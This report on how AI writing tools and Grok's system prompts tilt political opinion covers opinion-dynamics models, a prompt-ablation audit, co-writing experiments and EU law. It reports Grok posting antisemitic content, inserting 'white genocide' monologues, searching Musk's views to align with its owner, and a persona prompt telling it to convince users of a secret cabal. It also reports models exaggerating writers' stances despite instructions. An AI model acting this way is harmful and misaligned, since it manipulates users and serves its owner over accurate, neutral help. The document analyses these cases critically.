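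Without AI, yⱼ(t) would equal xⱼ(t). In the simplest version with AI, an edit turns an opinion x into y = mx + (1 − m)ν. Here m is the fraction of the original opinion that the edit keeps, and ν (nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The edit pulls every other opinion towards ν. This has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour who always holds the opinion ν.

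Suppose a network starts with an average opinion of 0.5 on the carbon tax, the AI's neutral point is 0.7 and m is 0.8. Editing everyone's first posts moves the average to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54, a one-off bias of 0.04.

If everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3, the average opinion after one round of reading is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.54 = 0.528. People then write posts that reflect this new average, and the AI pulls those towards 0.7 as well. The average rises to about 0.544 in the next round and 0.552 in the one after, then settles near 0.564. The final shift of about 0.064 is larger than the one-off bias because the AI edits opinions it has already influenced. The shift stops growing because people keep giving some weight to their starting opinions.

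If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, there is a formula for the number by which the network multiplies the one-off bias:

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

In this example the multiplier is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 1.59. The network amplifies the bias only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. If stubbornness were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the multiplier would be 0.83, so the final shift would be smaller than the one-off bias.

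"Balanced influence" means that the attention each person receives adds up to the same total, as it would if all connections were between friends who influence each other equally. X is very different because a few accounts have enormous audiences. The formula also assumes that everyone uses the tool. The edit pulls every opinion towards 0.7, so it would weaken a strongly favourable post, turning 0.9 into 0.86. But in the editing experiment, models made several favourable posts more favourable.

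The researchers relaxed these assumptions in simulations on real networks, including one of about 81,000 Twitter users. They replaced the simple formula for edits with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits, gave users varying levels of stubbornness and let only some of them use AI. When 60% of users adopted it, the average opinion on abortion always shifted toward Gemma's bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

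In the most extreme case, the final shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias, but the change in opinion can still be small. In the simple version of the model, the average can never move past the AI's neutral point, so the total shift in the carbon-tax example must be less than 0.2. A multiplier of 8.9 would therefore require a one-off bias below about 0.022. The largest multipliers occur with the gentlest edits, which are also the least likely to be noticed by users.

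Other researchers have checked the original Friedkin–Johnsen model against experiments with people, but the version with AI editing has no such support yet. The simulated users take every edited post at face value, and the same AI model edits their posts throughout the simulation. The simulations show that amplification is possible on networks with a realistic structure, but they don't show that LinkedIn's tool changed its users' opinions.

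### "Explain this post" on X

X has published the instructions it gives Grok for "Explain this post". They include four guidelines on content. Grok should include only relevant and interesting context, avoid stating the obvious, and use scientific evidence while being critical of sources. The remaining guideline reads: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unfashionable opinions.)

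Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature using these instructions and a version of Grok 4.1 that could search X and the web. They chose 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, all written in 2016 and still online. Grok generated five explanations of each post, each with three bullet points, for a total of 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then classified each claim as favouring abortion, opposing it or being neutral.

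Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. More than half of its claims about pro-life posts were supportive, and 4% were opposed. The researchers define support bias as the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim supports a pro-choice one, and they estimated it at 0.24 (95% credible interval 0.09 to 0.38). On a similar measure for contradiction, Grok contradicted pro-choice posts more often, by a small but statistically significant 0.04.

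They then removed one guideline at a time and generated new explanations. Including the guideline about mainstream narratives increased the support bias by about 0.20, most of the total. Without it, neither measure showed a statistically significant bias. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both biases. The guideline on scientific evidence, for example, reduced the number of neutral claims but added claims on both sides.

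This is stronger causal evidence than anything in the editing experiment. The posts, the model and the judge stayed the same while one sentence changed, so that sentence must account for most of the tilt. The tilt therefore has a designed cause, since people wrote the sentence and approved it for use.

The ablation is much weaker evidence of what those people wanted. The guideline does not mention abortion or conservatives. Its author may have wanted explanations that question received opinion on every subject, without considering what Grok would treat as the mainstream view of abortion. Grok may have learned from its training text to associate "mainstream narratives" with liberal newspapers and "based" with the online right. In that case, the tilt emerged from a deliberate instruction combined with associations that nobody chose. But an author who wanted a conservative tilt could have chosen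 the same words because they sound neutral. The published instructions fit both explanations, so telling them apart would take other evidence, such as internal test results or messages.

Tests on other subjects would help a little. If the guideline made Grok challenge a conservative consensus as readily as a liberal one, a general tendency towards contrarian explanations would be the better account. If it made Grok favour conservatives on every subject, there would be more reason to suspect a political aim, although associations from Grok's training could also produce that pattern.

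It is also unclear which words in the guideline caused the imbalance. Wachter and colleagues attribute it to the instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, but the researchers removed the whole sentence, including the word "based" and the request to remain objective. A company that wanted to keep the useful part of the guideline would need to test the phrases separately.

The sample is small, with 1,170 claims about only 78 posts. The researchers' statistical model accounts for similarities among claims about the same post. The posts are ten years old and cover a single topic. The pro-life posts may also have contained more statements that Grok could easily support with facts.

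Using a language model as the judge adds another uncertainty, because GPT-5.4 may apply its own standard of neutrality. The examples in its instructions also treat some factual statements as taking a side, such as counting a sentence that compares the risk of death from abortion and from childbirth as favouring abortion. These problems affect the measured size of the original bias more than the result of the ablation. A judge with a constant lean, or a skewed set of posts, would have distorted the results both with and without the guideline, so neither easily explains why the bias almost vanished when the researchers removed the guideline.

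### Experiments on writers and readers

Neither the editing experiment nor the audit measured anyone's opinions. The first large experiment to measure the opinions of people using an AI writing tool gave them a deliberately biased one. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue to one group that social media was good for society and to another that it was bad.

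People who wrote with an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). They were also more likely to agree with the assistant in a survey afterwards. The researchers chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views, which probably made opinions easier to shift.

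When a participant argued strongly for one side, GPT-3 tended to go along with it, so the researchers kept the assistant biased by inserting the hidden instruction again just before the participant's latest sentence. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what an operator could achieve on purpose than of what a tool does when nobody has told it to persuade. A follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 extended the research to more divisive issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, told the magazine that few people realise AI is pushing them towards a view.

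*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary models that had not been told to take a side. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version of each paragraph from the participant's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points or full paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own.

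Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI might have been involved. On 100-point scales, writers with AI help seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, which gives some support to the idea that a cheerful tone contributes to the editing tilt. The distortions were smaller but still present when the model started from a full paragraph.

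A model can make people on both sides look more extreme and, as a separate effect, shift the average opinion towards one side. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (against gun control) to 1 (for it), a model moves a supporter from 0.7 to 0.9 and an opponent from 0.3 to 0.2. Both now look more extreme, and the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.55.

As in the editing experiment, models from different makers behaved alike. Röttger and colleagues think this is most likely because developers train models to produce text that human raters prefer, and raters may like writing that sounds informed, confident and upbeat. That explanation concerns post-training, whereas Tsirtsis and colleagues pointed to shared internet text. Neither team tested its explanation by retraining a model.

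The AI's versions also influenced readers more. In another experiment, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. Paragraphs by AI moved them 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where it had changed this least.

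Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the AI versions more persuasive. But they did not assign distortion at random, and their main study found that AI changed impressions most when the person's own writing was weak. A large advantage for the AI version may therefore partly reflect how unpersuasive the original paragraph was.

The researchers told the models to preserve the writer's position, but this did not significantly reduce the exaggeration, just as telling the AI to keep the user's meaning had not prevented a tilt in the editing experiment. They then trained software to predict how readers would perceive a paragraph, had the AI write several drafts, and used the predictions to select the draft closest to the writer's own position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. However, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version fell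 from 58.9% to 48.8%, apparently because the selected drafts sounded less clear and confident. A developer who knows this and keeps the more popular version accepts the exaggeration as a foreseen side effect.

Warning the writers did not help either. Some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, an effect most writers said they did not want. Those who saw the notice edited the text no more often than those who didn't, and were just as likely to prefer the AI's version.

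Warnings may work better on people whom a chatbot is trying to persuade. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. The people who were warned knew they were talking to an AI and had a partisan reason to distrust it. Readers of an AI-edited post on a social network usually have neither advantage, because the post appears under another person's name.

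## Changes to Grok's instructions

The guideline behind "Explain this post" is one of many instructions that Musk's company xAI has written for Grok. Nobody outside the company knows what the guideline's author wanted. There is more evidence about Grok's instructions as a whole, because Musk has often said publicly which answers he dislikes, and xAI has published many of its system prompts since May 2025. Users can talk to Grok privately in an app or tag it on X, where it usually replies in a public post of under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact.

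### Instructions that named their subject

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved (Fortune, 2025).

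On 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X. For a few hours, it kept bringing up attacks on white South Africans. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for a player's statistics and received them, followed by a monologue about white farmers. Another user asked how often HBO had changed its name and got a short answer followed by a passage on "white genocide". According to SpaceDaily, when someone asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators had instructed it to address the subject.

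xAI largely confirmed Grok's explanation of its behaviour, although chatbots can invent such explanations. The company said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but did not quote the instruction or name the person responsible. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change bypassed its review process. The company reversed the change, promised further checks on employees and, as IT-Online reports, began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

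In both episodes the instruction named its subject, so its author presumably wanted Grok to treat that subject differently. It is unclear who else shared that aim. Musk had earlier accused South African leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", which gave critics a reason to suspect him, but no published evidence shows that he ordered the change. Its author probably did not want the topic to appear in answers about baseball, since those answers exposed the change within hours.

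### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. In early July, he announced that Grok had improved significantly and that users would notice a difference.

By 6 July xAI had added two lines to the published prompt. They told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and that it "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Grok soon told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

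Other answers were openly antisemitic. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* quotes one claiming that Jewish executives dominate the major film studios and influence their content with progressive ideology. Before the update, Grok had criticised "antisemitic myths" on the same subject. After the update, it also told users to look out for common Jewish surnames among political radicals, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

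xAI apologised, took Grok offline for a time and withdrew the line about politically incorrect claims. But its later explanation blamed a prompt with different wording, which told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this wording does not appear in the history of prompts xAI had published. Journalists and users who blamed the published line may therefore have been looking at the wrong sentence, or at only one of several causes.

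Musk had asked for answers that broke with the mainstream press, and the reply about Democrats fits that request. The praise of Hitler embarrassed xAI and forced it to retreat, and nothing suggests that the company wanted it. The praise is best described as an emergent effect of a deliberate instruction. However, The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. If that prompt led to further offensive posts, xAI could no longer call them unforeseen.

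### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. It displays some of its reasoning and can search the web and X before it answers. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, noted that it was checking whether his views "guide the answer", and replied "Israel". Other users saw the same kind of search, though in one reported case the model looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

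The Decoder found that Grok 4 also looked up Musk's opinions when asked about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when asked about the best type of mango. Critics took the searches as proof of control. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called them the "real smoking gun", more revealing than the antisemitic posts.

Willison thought the behaviour was probably unintended. Grok repeated its system prompt when he asked for it, and neither that prompt nor the instructions for the search tool mentioned Musk. The prompt included an instruction to consult sources representing all sides of a controversy. He guessed that Grok could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked up Musk when someone asked for its opinion. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several searches and produced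 a long comparison of both sides.

Four days later xAI gave much the same explanation. It said Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had also searched the web, found jokes about the July posts and answered "MechaHitler", so xAI told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

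This makes the searches the best candidate for an emergent effect among the four episodes. The available evidence suggests that the model inferred from its maker's identity whose opinion was relevant. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because the wording of the question cannot explain every case. When AFP asked "Should we colonize Mars?", which does not ask for Grok's own opinion, Grok still began with Musk's posts and gave his view as its main response, according to SpaceDaily. The tendency to favor the company's views must also have come from training, and outsiders cannot tell whether xAI rewarded answers that agreed with Musk or the model learned from ordinary text that employees tend to defer to their employers.

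### How a general instruction reaches subjects it never mentions

The July prompt did not mention films or Jewish people. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it, including the system prompt. In pre-training, it learns which opinions, sources and tones tend to occur together. A phrase such as "politically incorrect" is more common in some kinds of writing than in others, so including it in the prompt makes other features of those kinds of writing more likely.

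Suppose a model has learned two styles, a newspaper's and a contrarian internet forum's, and normally uses the forum style for 10% of its answers. A user asks what might spoil films for some viewers. The model produces an answer blaming Hollywood propaganda 1% of the time in the newspaper style and 30% of the time in the forum style. The overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. If a new instruction raises the forum style's share to 50%, the chance becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%, about four times as high. The answer to a question about mangoes would hardly change, because it would be much the same in either style.

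This example uses invented numbers and a model that switches between two patterns, whereas real models blend countless patterns. But it shows why an engineer who tests an instruction only on the topics it was written for can miss its effects elsewhere. The requirement that claims be well substantiated offered limited protection, because the same model judged whether they were, and an earlier line instructed it to distrust the media. Similarly, in the audit of "Explain this post", a single general guideline accounted for most of the tilt on abortion.

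### Grok's answers under successive prompts

The *New York Times* measured the effect of the prompts more systematically. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by submitting the questions through its API, the interface for software developers, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

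Under the May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it said data suggested the left was associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, when xAI had also told Grok not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData, 2025).

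The reporters varied the prompt, so their test is close to an ablation. If the underlying model stayed the same, the prompts caused the differences. But a count of questions is weak evidence of an overall shift. If 22 answers had moved right and 14 left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. The count also ignores how far each answer moved. The pattern across topics is more informative, and it suggests that xAI could not set Grok's politics just by rewriting a few sentences. No one has explained why the social answers moved left.

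The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that deliberate editorial choices caused the public version's slant. That fairly describes the prompts, which people wrote and revised after Musk's complaints, but it does not show that anyone chose each answer.

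WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk, Grok's owner, objected and promised to fix the answer by the next morning. The new answer was "low fertility rates", one of his long-standing concerns. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different days, but Musk publicly promised this change beforehand, which is good evidence that it was intended.

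### Grok's politics from late 2025 to late 2026

Grok did not come to support the right consistently. On the day of the November 2025 elections, conservative users complained that it was telling people to vote for Democrats. PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) is openly partisan and relies largely on users' screenshots, but its author also got Grok to recommend a Democratic-backed ballot measure in California.

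*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) had 7,434 people judge several leading models' answers to 200 prompts based on what Reddit users had written. Every model's default answers won more approval from liberals than from conservatives, except Grok's, which leaned left on some issues and right on others. *PoliticsBench* similarly found that Grok's answers varied widely but were near the centre on average.

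A test before the 2026 midterm elections produced a much more lopsided result. Convovo, a design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*, Convovo told the models to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%.

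Parikh then ran 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times. Grok declined to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. He concluded that GPT's preference was in the model itself, while Grok's depended on what it searched for and which sources it used. With search on, X appeared in 41% of Grok's answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026).

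Grok was more likely than GPT to look up both candidates, and it tended to switch to the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal. The test forced a choice through the API, while the consumer apps refused to answer the same direct question. The test shows that Grok's preference entered through the sources it picked, but not why it picked them. xAI might have instructed it to, or it might have learned in training to use search terms that lead to conservative sites.

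Results from Japan suggest that Grok isn't simply instructed to favour the right everywhere. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, profiles of invented voters and asked which of eleven parties each voter should support. According to Stanford FSI, letting a model search X moved its recommendations further left, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from American experience. If search results drive Grok's recommendations, its political lean may depend on which side publishes more of the material it finds.

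### What a published prompt leaves out

xAI's openness about its prompts has been useful. Users caught the February instruction because they could read it, and Babuschkin said the company left prompts unprotected so that people could see what it asked of Grok. But the published files are incomplete. Employees updated them by hand in July 2025, and Willison urged xAI to automate the process after finding that the blamed sentence was missing. In October 2026 the Convovo study found about 1,240 tokens in an API request to Grok that the researchers could neither read nor remove, as UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports. They may contain harmless technical text or political guidance.

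Unannounced changes can also affect only some users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) repeatedly had Grok 4 score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with higher scores meaning stronger endorsement. In October 2025 the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33.2. Two weeks later all were between 70 and 75. The average through the API stayed at 24.8, so the change was probably in the website's configuration, not the underlying model. xAI published no explanation. A researcher who tested only the API would have missed the change, and the *Times* method has the same weakness.

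In 2025 Grok's website accidentally exposed the prompts for its optional characters, including one that instructed the model to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. Whoever wrote that prompt intended to change what users believed, at least during the conversation, though users may have treated it as entertainment.

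Even a complete set of prompts would not show what happened in training. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that in June 2025 Musk asked X users to send "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant claims that were politically incorrect but true. Outsiders do not know how many of the replies xAI used, which answers its raters or automated reward signals favoured in post-training, or whether filters block some answers after the model has written them. If training had taught Grok to share Musk's opinions, the July line about independent analysis might stop it from looking up his views but leave its own unchanged.

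In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with about 885,000 articles. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) cites early studies that found the encyclopedia further to the right than Wikipedia and less neutral about politicians. The prompts for the chat assistant and the X bot do not show how xAI produced those articles.

### The aim of truth-seeking

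xAI says that Grok is "maximally truth-seeking". In early 2026 a spokesperson told Fox News that the new Grok 4.20 was "engineered to pursue maximum truth" where other models had succumbed to the "woke mind virus". The claim that rivals lean left has support. Most models do on several measures, and their training text contains more left-leaning than right-leaning material. A developer who wanted a neutral model would therefore have reason to push against that lean, and the result would look like a shift to the right. Several of xAI's published instructions also favour independence. A later Grok 4 prompt, reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), let the model ignore demands for a partisan answer and pursue a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead.

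Critics reply that Musk treats disagreement with him as error. Their best evidence is the question about Western civilisation, which has no factual answer for an engineer to correct. His objection to the answer on political violence is even harder to defend, because the claim he objected to had research behind it. Newsmax's *Musk* (2026) reports that when Grok 4.20 appeared, he praised it for answering a flat "No" to the question of whether the United States was built on stolen land. A short, confident answer to a disputed historical and moral question is not obviously more truthful than one that explains the dispute.

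The two readings are partly compatible, because Musk may sincerely believe his opinions are true. He would then see making Grok more truthful and making it agree with him as the same task. His sincerity would affect how people judge him, but he would still have intended the change in Grok's answers.

None of these tests measured how far those answers change users' opinions. *Asking Grok* (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges on X and found that 76.8% of the people who tagged Grok did so only once. The median tag came about five hours after a conversation began, and Grok's replies reached limited audiences.

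## Whether intention matters, in law and in theories of manipulation

Musk may believe that Grok becomes more truthful when it agrees with him. His belief would matter under a legal rule that depends on what people meant a system to do, but not under one that depends on what the system does. The US order against intentionally encoded political judgements is the first kind of rule, and European Union law has both kinds.

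### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. Because of the word "or", a regulator does not have to prove that anyone intended the distortion.

The ban has several other conditions, all of which must hold. Someone must put the system on the market or use it. The system must deploy subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. These must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The result must cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

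The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* do not take the word "purposefully" to require intention, although it seems to. They apply the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A model might, for example, learn manipulation from its training text or learn to game the people who rate its answers. But the ban does not apply to "merely incidental" manipulation as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

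The guidelines illustrate this with a chatbot meant to encourage healthy habits. If it exploits some users' weaknesses and pushes them into dangerous exercise, its maker may violate the ban without intending any harm. Much as under a negligence rule, liability depends on whether the maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

The law can also treat an unchanged system differently once the company knows what it does. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. According to the guidelines, a system that disadvantages poor people because of skewed training data does not automatically exploit them. But it counts as exploitation if the company knows that the system unlawfully discriminates and is likely to cause them significant harm, and fails to correct it. In the carbon-tax example, the managers' position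 changed in the same way when an analyst found the tilt.

The harm condition probably excludes most of the influence that researchers have measured on feeds and chatbots. The Commission accepts that a system can distort how people form opinions, but the harms it lists are physical, psychological, financial and economic. Wider damage to society may compound these harms. A person who becomes slightly more conservative after seven weeks on X has not obviously suffered any of them. A chatbot that incited users to violence could meet the condition much more easily.

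The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says the bans should be read narrowly because the penalties are so severe. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* criticises the guidelines for lacking concrete examples about elections.

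### Systems intended to influence votes

Annex III, point 8(b), of the AI Act covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum", or how people vote. It classifies them as high-risk but does not ban them. Their developers will have to manage risks, test for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in instructions, advertising and technical documents. A campaign chatbot that its maker sells as a way to win votes clearly qualifies. The owner in the carbon-tax example might escape, because he orders the weight in private and describes the feed as a place for conversation. A rule about purpose could therefore miss companies that hide their aims.

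The Commission's draft guidelines may reduce this problem because they refer to a system's "underlying objectives". A regulator could perhaps use that phrase to look beyond the company's documents, but would still need evidence of a hidden aim. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* quotes the draft as requiring that a system be "directed towards electoral influence, not merely be incidentally capable of it". This requirement excludes general recommender systems, although the draft acknowledges that they can influence political opinions. The organisation wants the final version to include recommenders specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content.

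The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* also classifies software that targets political advertisements or matches voters with parties as high-risk, but not software that drafts slogans for a party to review. A tool that checks campaign texts and suggests new wording could be exempt because it only improves work that people have already done. The editing experiments give reason to doubt that assumption, since models shifted the opinions in posts despite instructions to preserve them.

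General chatbots may count as high-risk if they lack safeguards against giving voting advice. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT seem to have at least one such safeguard, since they refused to pick a candidate in Convovo's test. The high-risk rules will not apply to standalone systems until December 2027, and the Commission is due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Risks from how a platform works

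Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks from the "design or functioning" of their services and from how people use them. These risks include "actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find, for example by adapting their recommender systems.

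This duty does not depend on anyone's aims. If the fall in support for the carbon tax were serious enough to count as a risk to civic discourse, the platform would have the same duties whether the owner ordered the weight or tuning software found it. The Commission's proceedings against TikTok, for example, concern how it managed risks to elections, including the risk that outsiders would exploit its recommender through coordinated fake activity, according to the University of Groningen's *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*. TikTok could have failed to manage that risk properly even if it wanted to keep the outsiders out.

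A weakness is that the platform is the first to assess its own risks, although independent auditors must check its compliance and approved researchers can request data.

| Rule | What it depends on | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Objective or effect, with significant harm | In application since February 2025 |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Intended use | Applies from December 2027 |
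| DSA, Article 34 | Systemic risk from a service's design, functioning or use | Already in application for very large platforms |

### Whether small tilts escape these rules

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves a gap for AI tools that slightly tilt what people write and read. They go through the relevant duties in turn:

- Providers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for tilts in edited text.
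- Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations must also reduce systemic risks. The researchers doubt that a biased edit would qualify, because the Act's examples are more serious, such as illegal or false content.
- Annex III does not apply, because influencing votes is not the stated goal of these tools.
- A labelling duty applies to AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. It has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.
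- The DSA might not apply either, because a biased edit need not contain anything false.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Pingen's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, though the researchers describe it as not yet in force. Their legal argument also omits Article 5(1)(a), the provision that most clearly covers unintended effects.

Adding that article probably doesn't close the gap. A user can read an edited post before publishing it, and it would be hard to call a small change in tone an appreciable impairment of anyone's judgement. The harm condition is also an obstacle. Under the Commission's guidelines, the number of people affected is relevant to harm, but the effect on individuals must also be "material and significant in each case".

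That requirement excludes influence that is tiny for each person but large in total. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum, and a tilt in edited posts leads one voter in 200 to switch sides. The 50,000 switches change the margin by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point, which could decide a close result. Yet the voters who switched have suffered no obvious harm. The effect on each person would be too small for the ban to apply, whether or not somebody had designed the tilt.

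The argument about the DSA is weaker. Article 34 lists negative effects on civic discourse separately from illegal content, and its wording doesn't require a falsehood. The researchers base the falsehood requirement partly on EU policy documents about disinformation, which is a narrower subject. "Explain this post" is part of X, so X's duty to assess risks could cover a proven bias in its explanations. The DSA would be harder to apply to a standalone writing assistant, unless the assistant belonged to a service that the DSA covers.

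Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that proof of an effect on votes could change their conclusion about the AI Act. Under the draft guidelines, however, whether Annex III covers a system depends on what the system is for, whether or not it succeeds. Evidence that a tool had unintentionally changed votes would therefore help a case under Article 5(1)(a) or the DSA more than one under Annex III. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* goes further than the researchers' legal analysis by stating their doubts as fact in its headline.

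Enforcement is uncertain too. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. The breaches concerned paid verification, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not a political tilt in the feed. Tsirtsis and colleagues also cite large technology companies' opposition to EU rules as a reason to doubt that regulators will enforce them effectively.

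### The Paris investigation of X

A criminal case in France concerns the accusation that X deliberately changed its ranking to influence politics. Paris prosecutors received two complaints on 12 January 2025, according to the Portuguese newspaper Observador. Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament, complained about recent changes to the algorithm, a narrower range of voices and Musk's personal interventions in running the platform. A cybersecurity director in the public service alleged that a major change was showing users large amounts of hateful political content in order to skew democratic debate in France.

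Both complaints describe what users saw and make a claim about who caused it. Laurent Buanec, the head of X in France, replied that month that the platform had designed its algorithm to avoid offering hateful content. Even if it was designed that way, the algorithm could still have shown people such content.

Prosecutors opened a police investigation on 9 July 2025. They said they had relied on their own checks, contributions from French researchers and information from public institutions. The suspected offences were tampering with the operation of an automated data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one, in both cases as an organised group. X denied the accusations. It also refused to give investigators its recommendation algorithm and data about users' posts, saying it had a legal right to refuse and that the investigation was political.

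The refusal is weak evidence of guilt, because a company may want to protect trade secrets or its users' data, or may distrust the experts who would examine its system. But by refusing, X also withheld material that might have helped to clear it.

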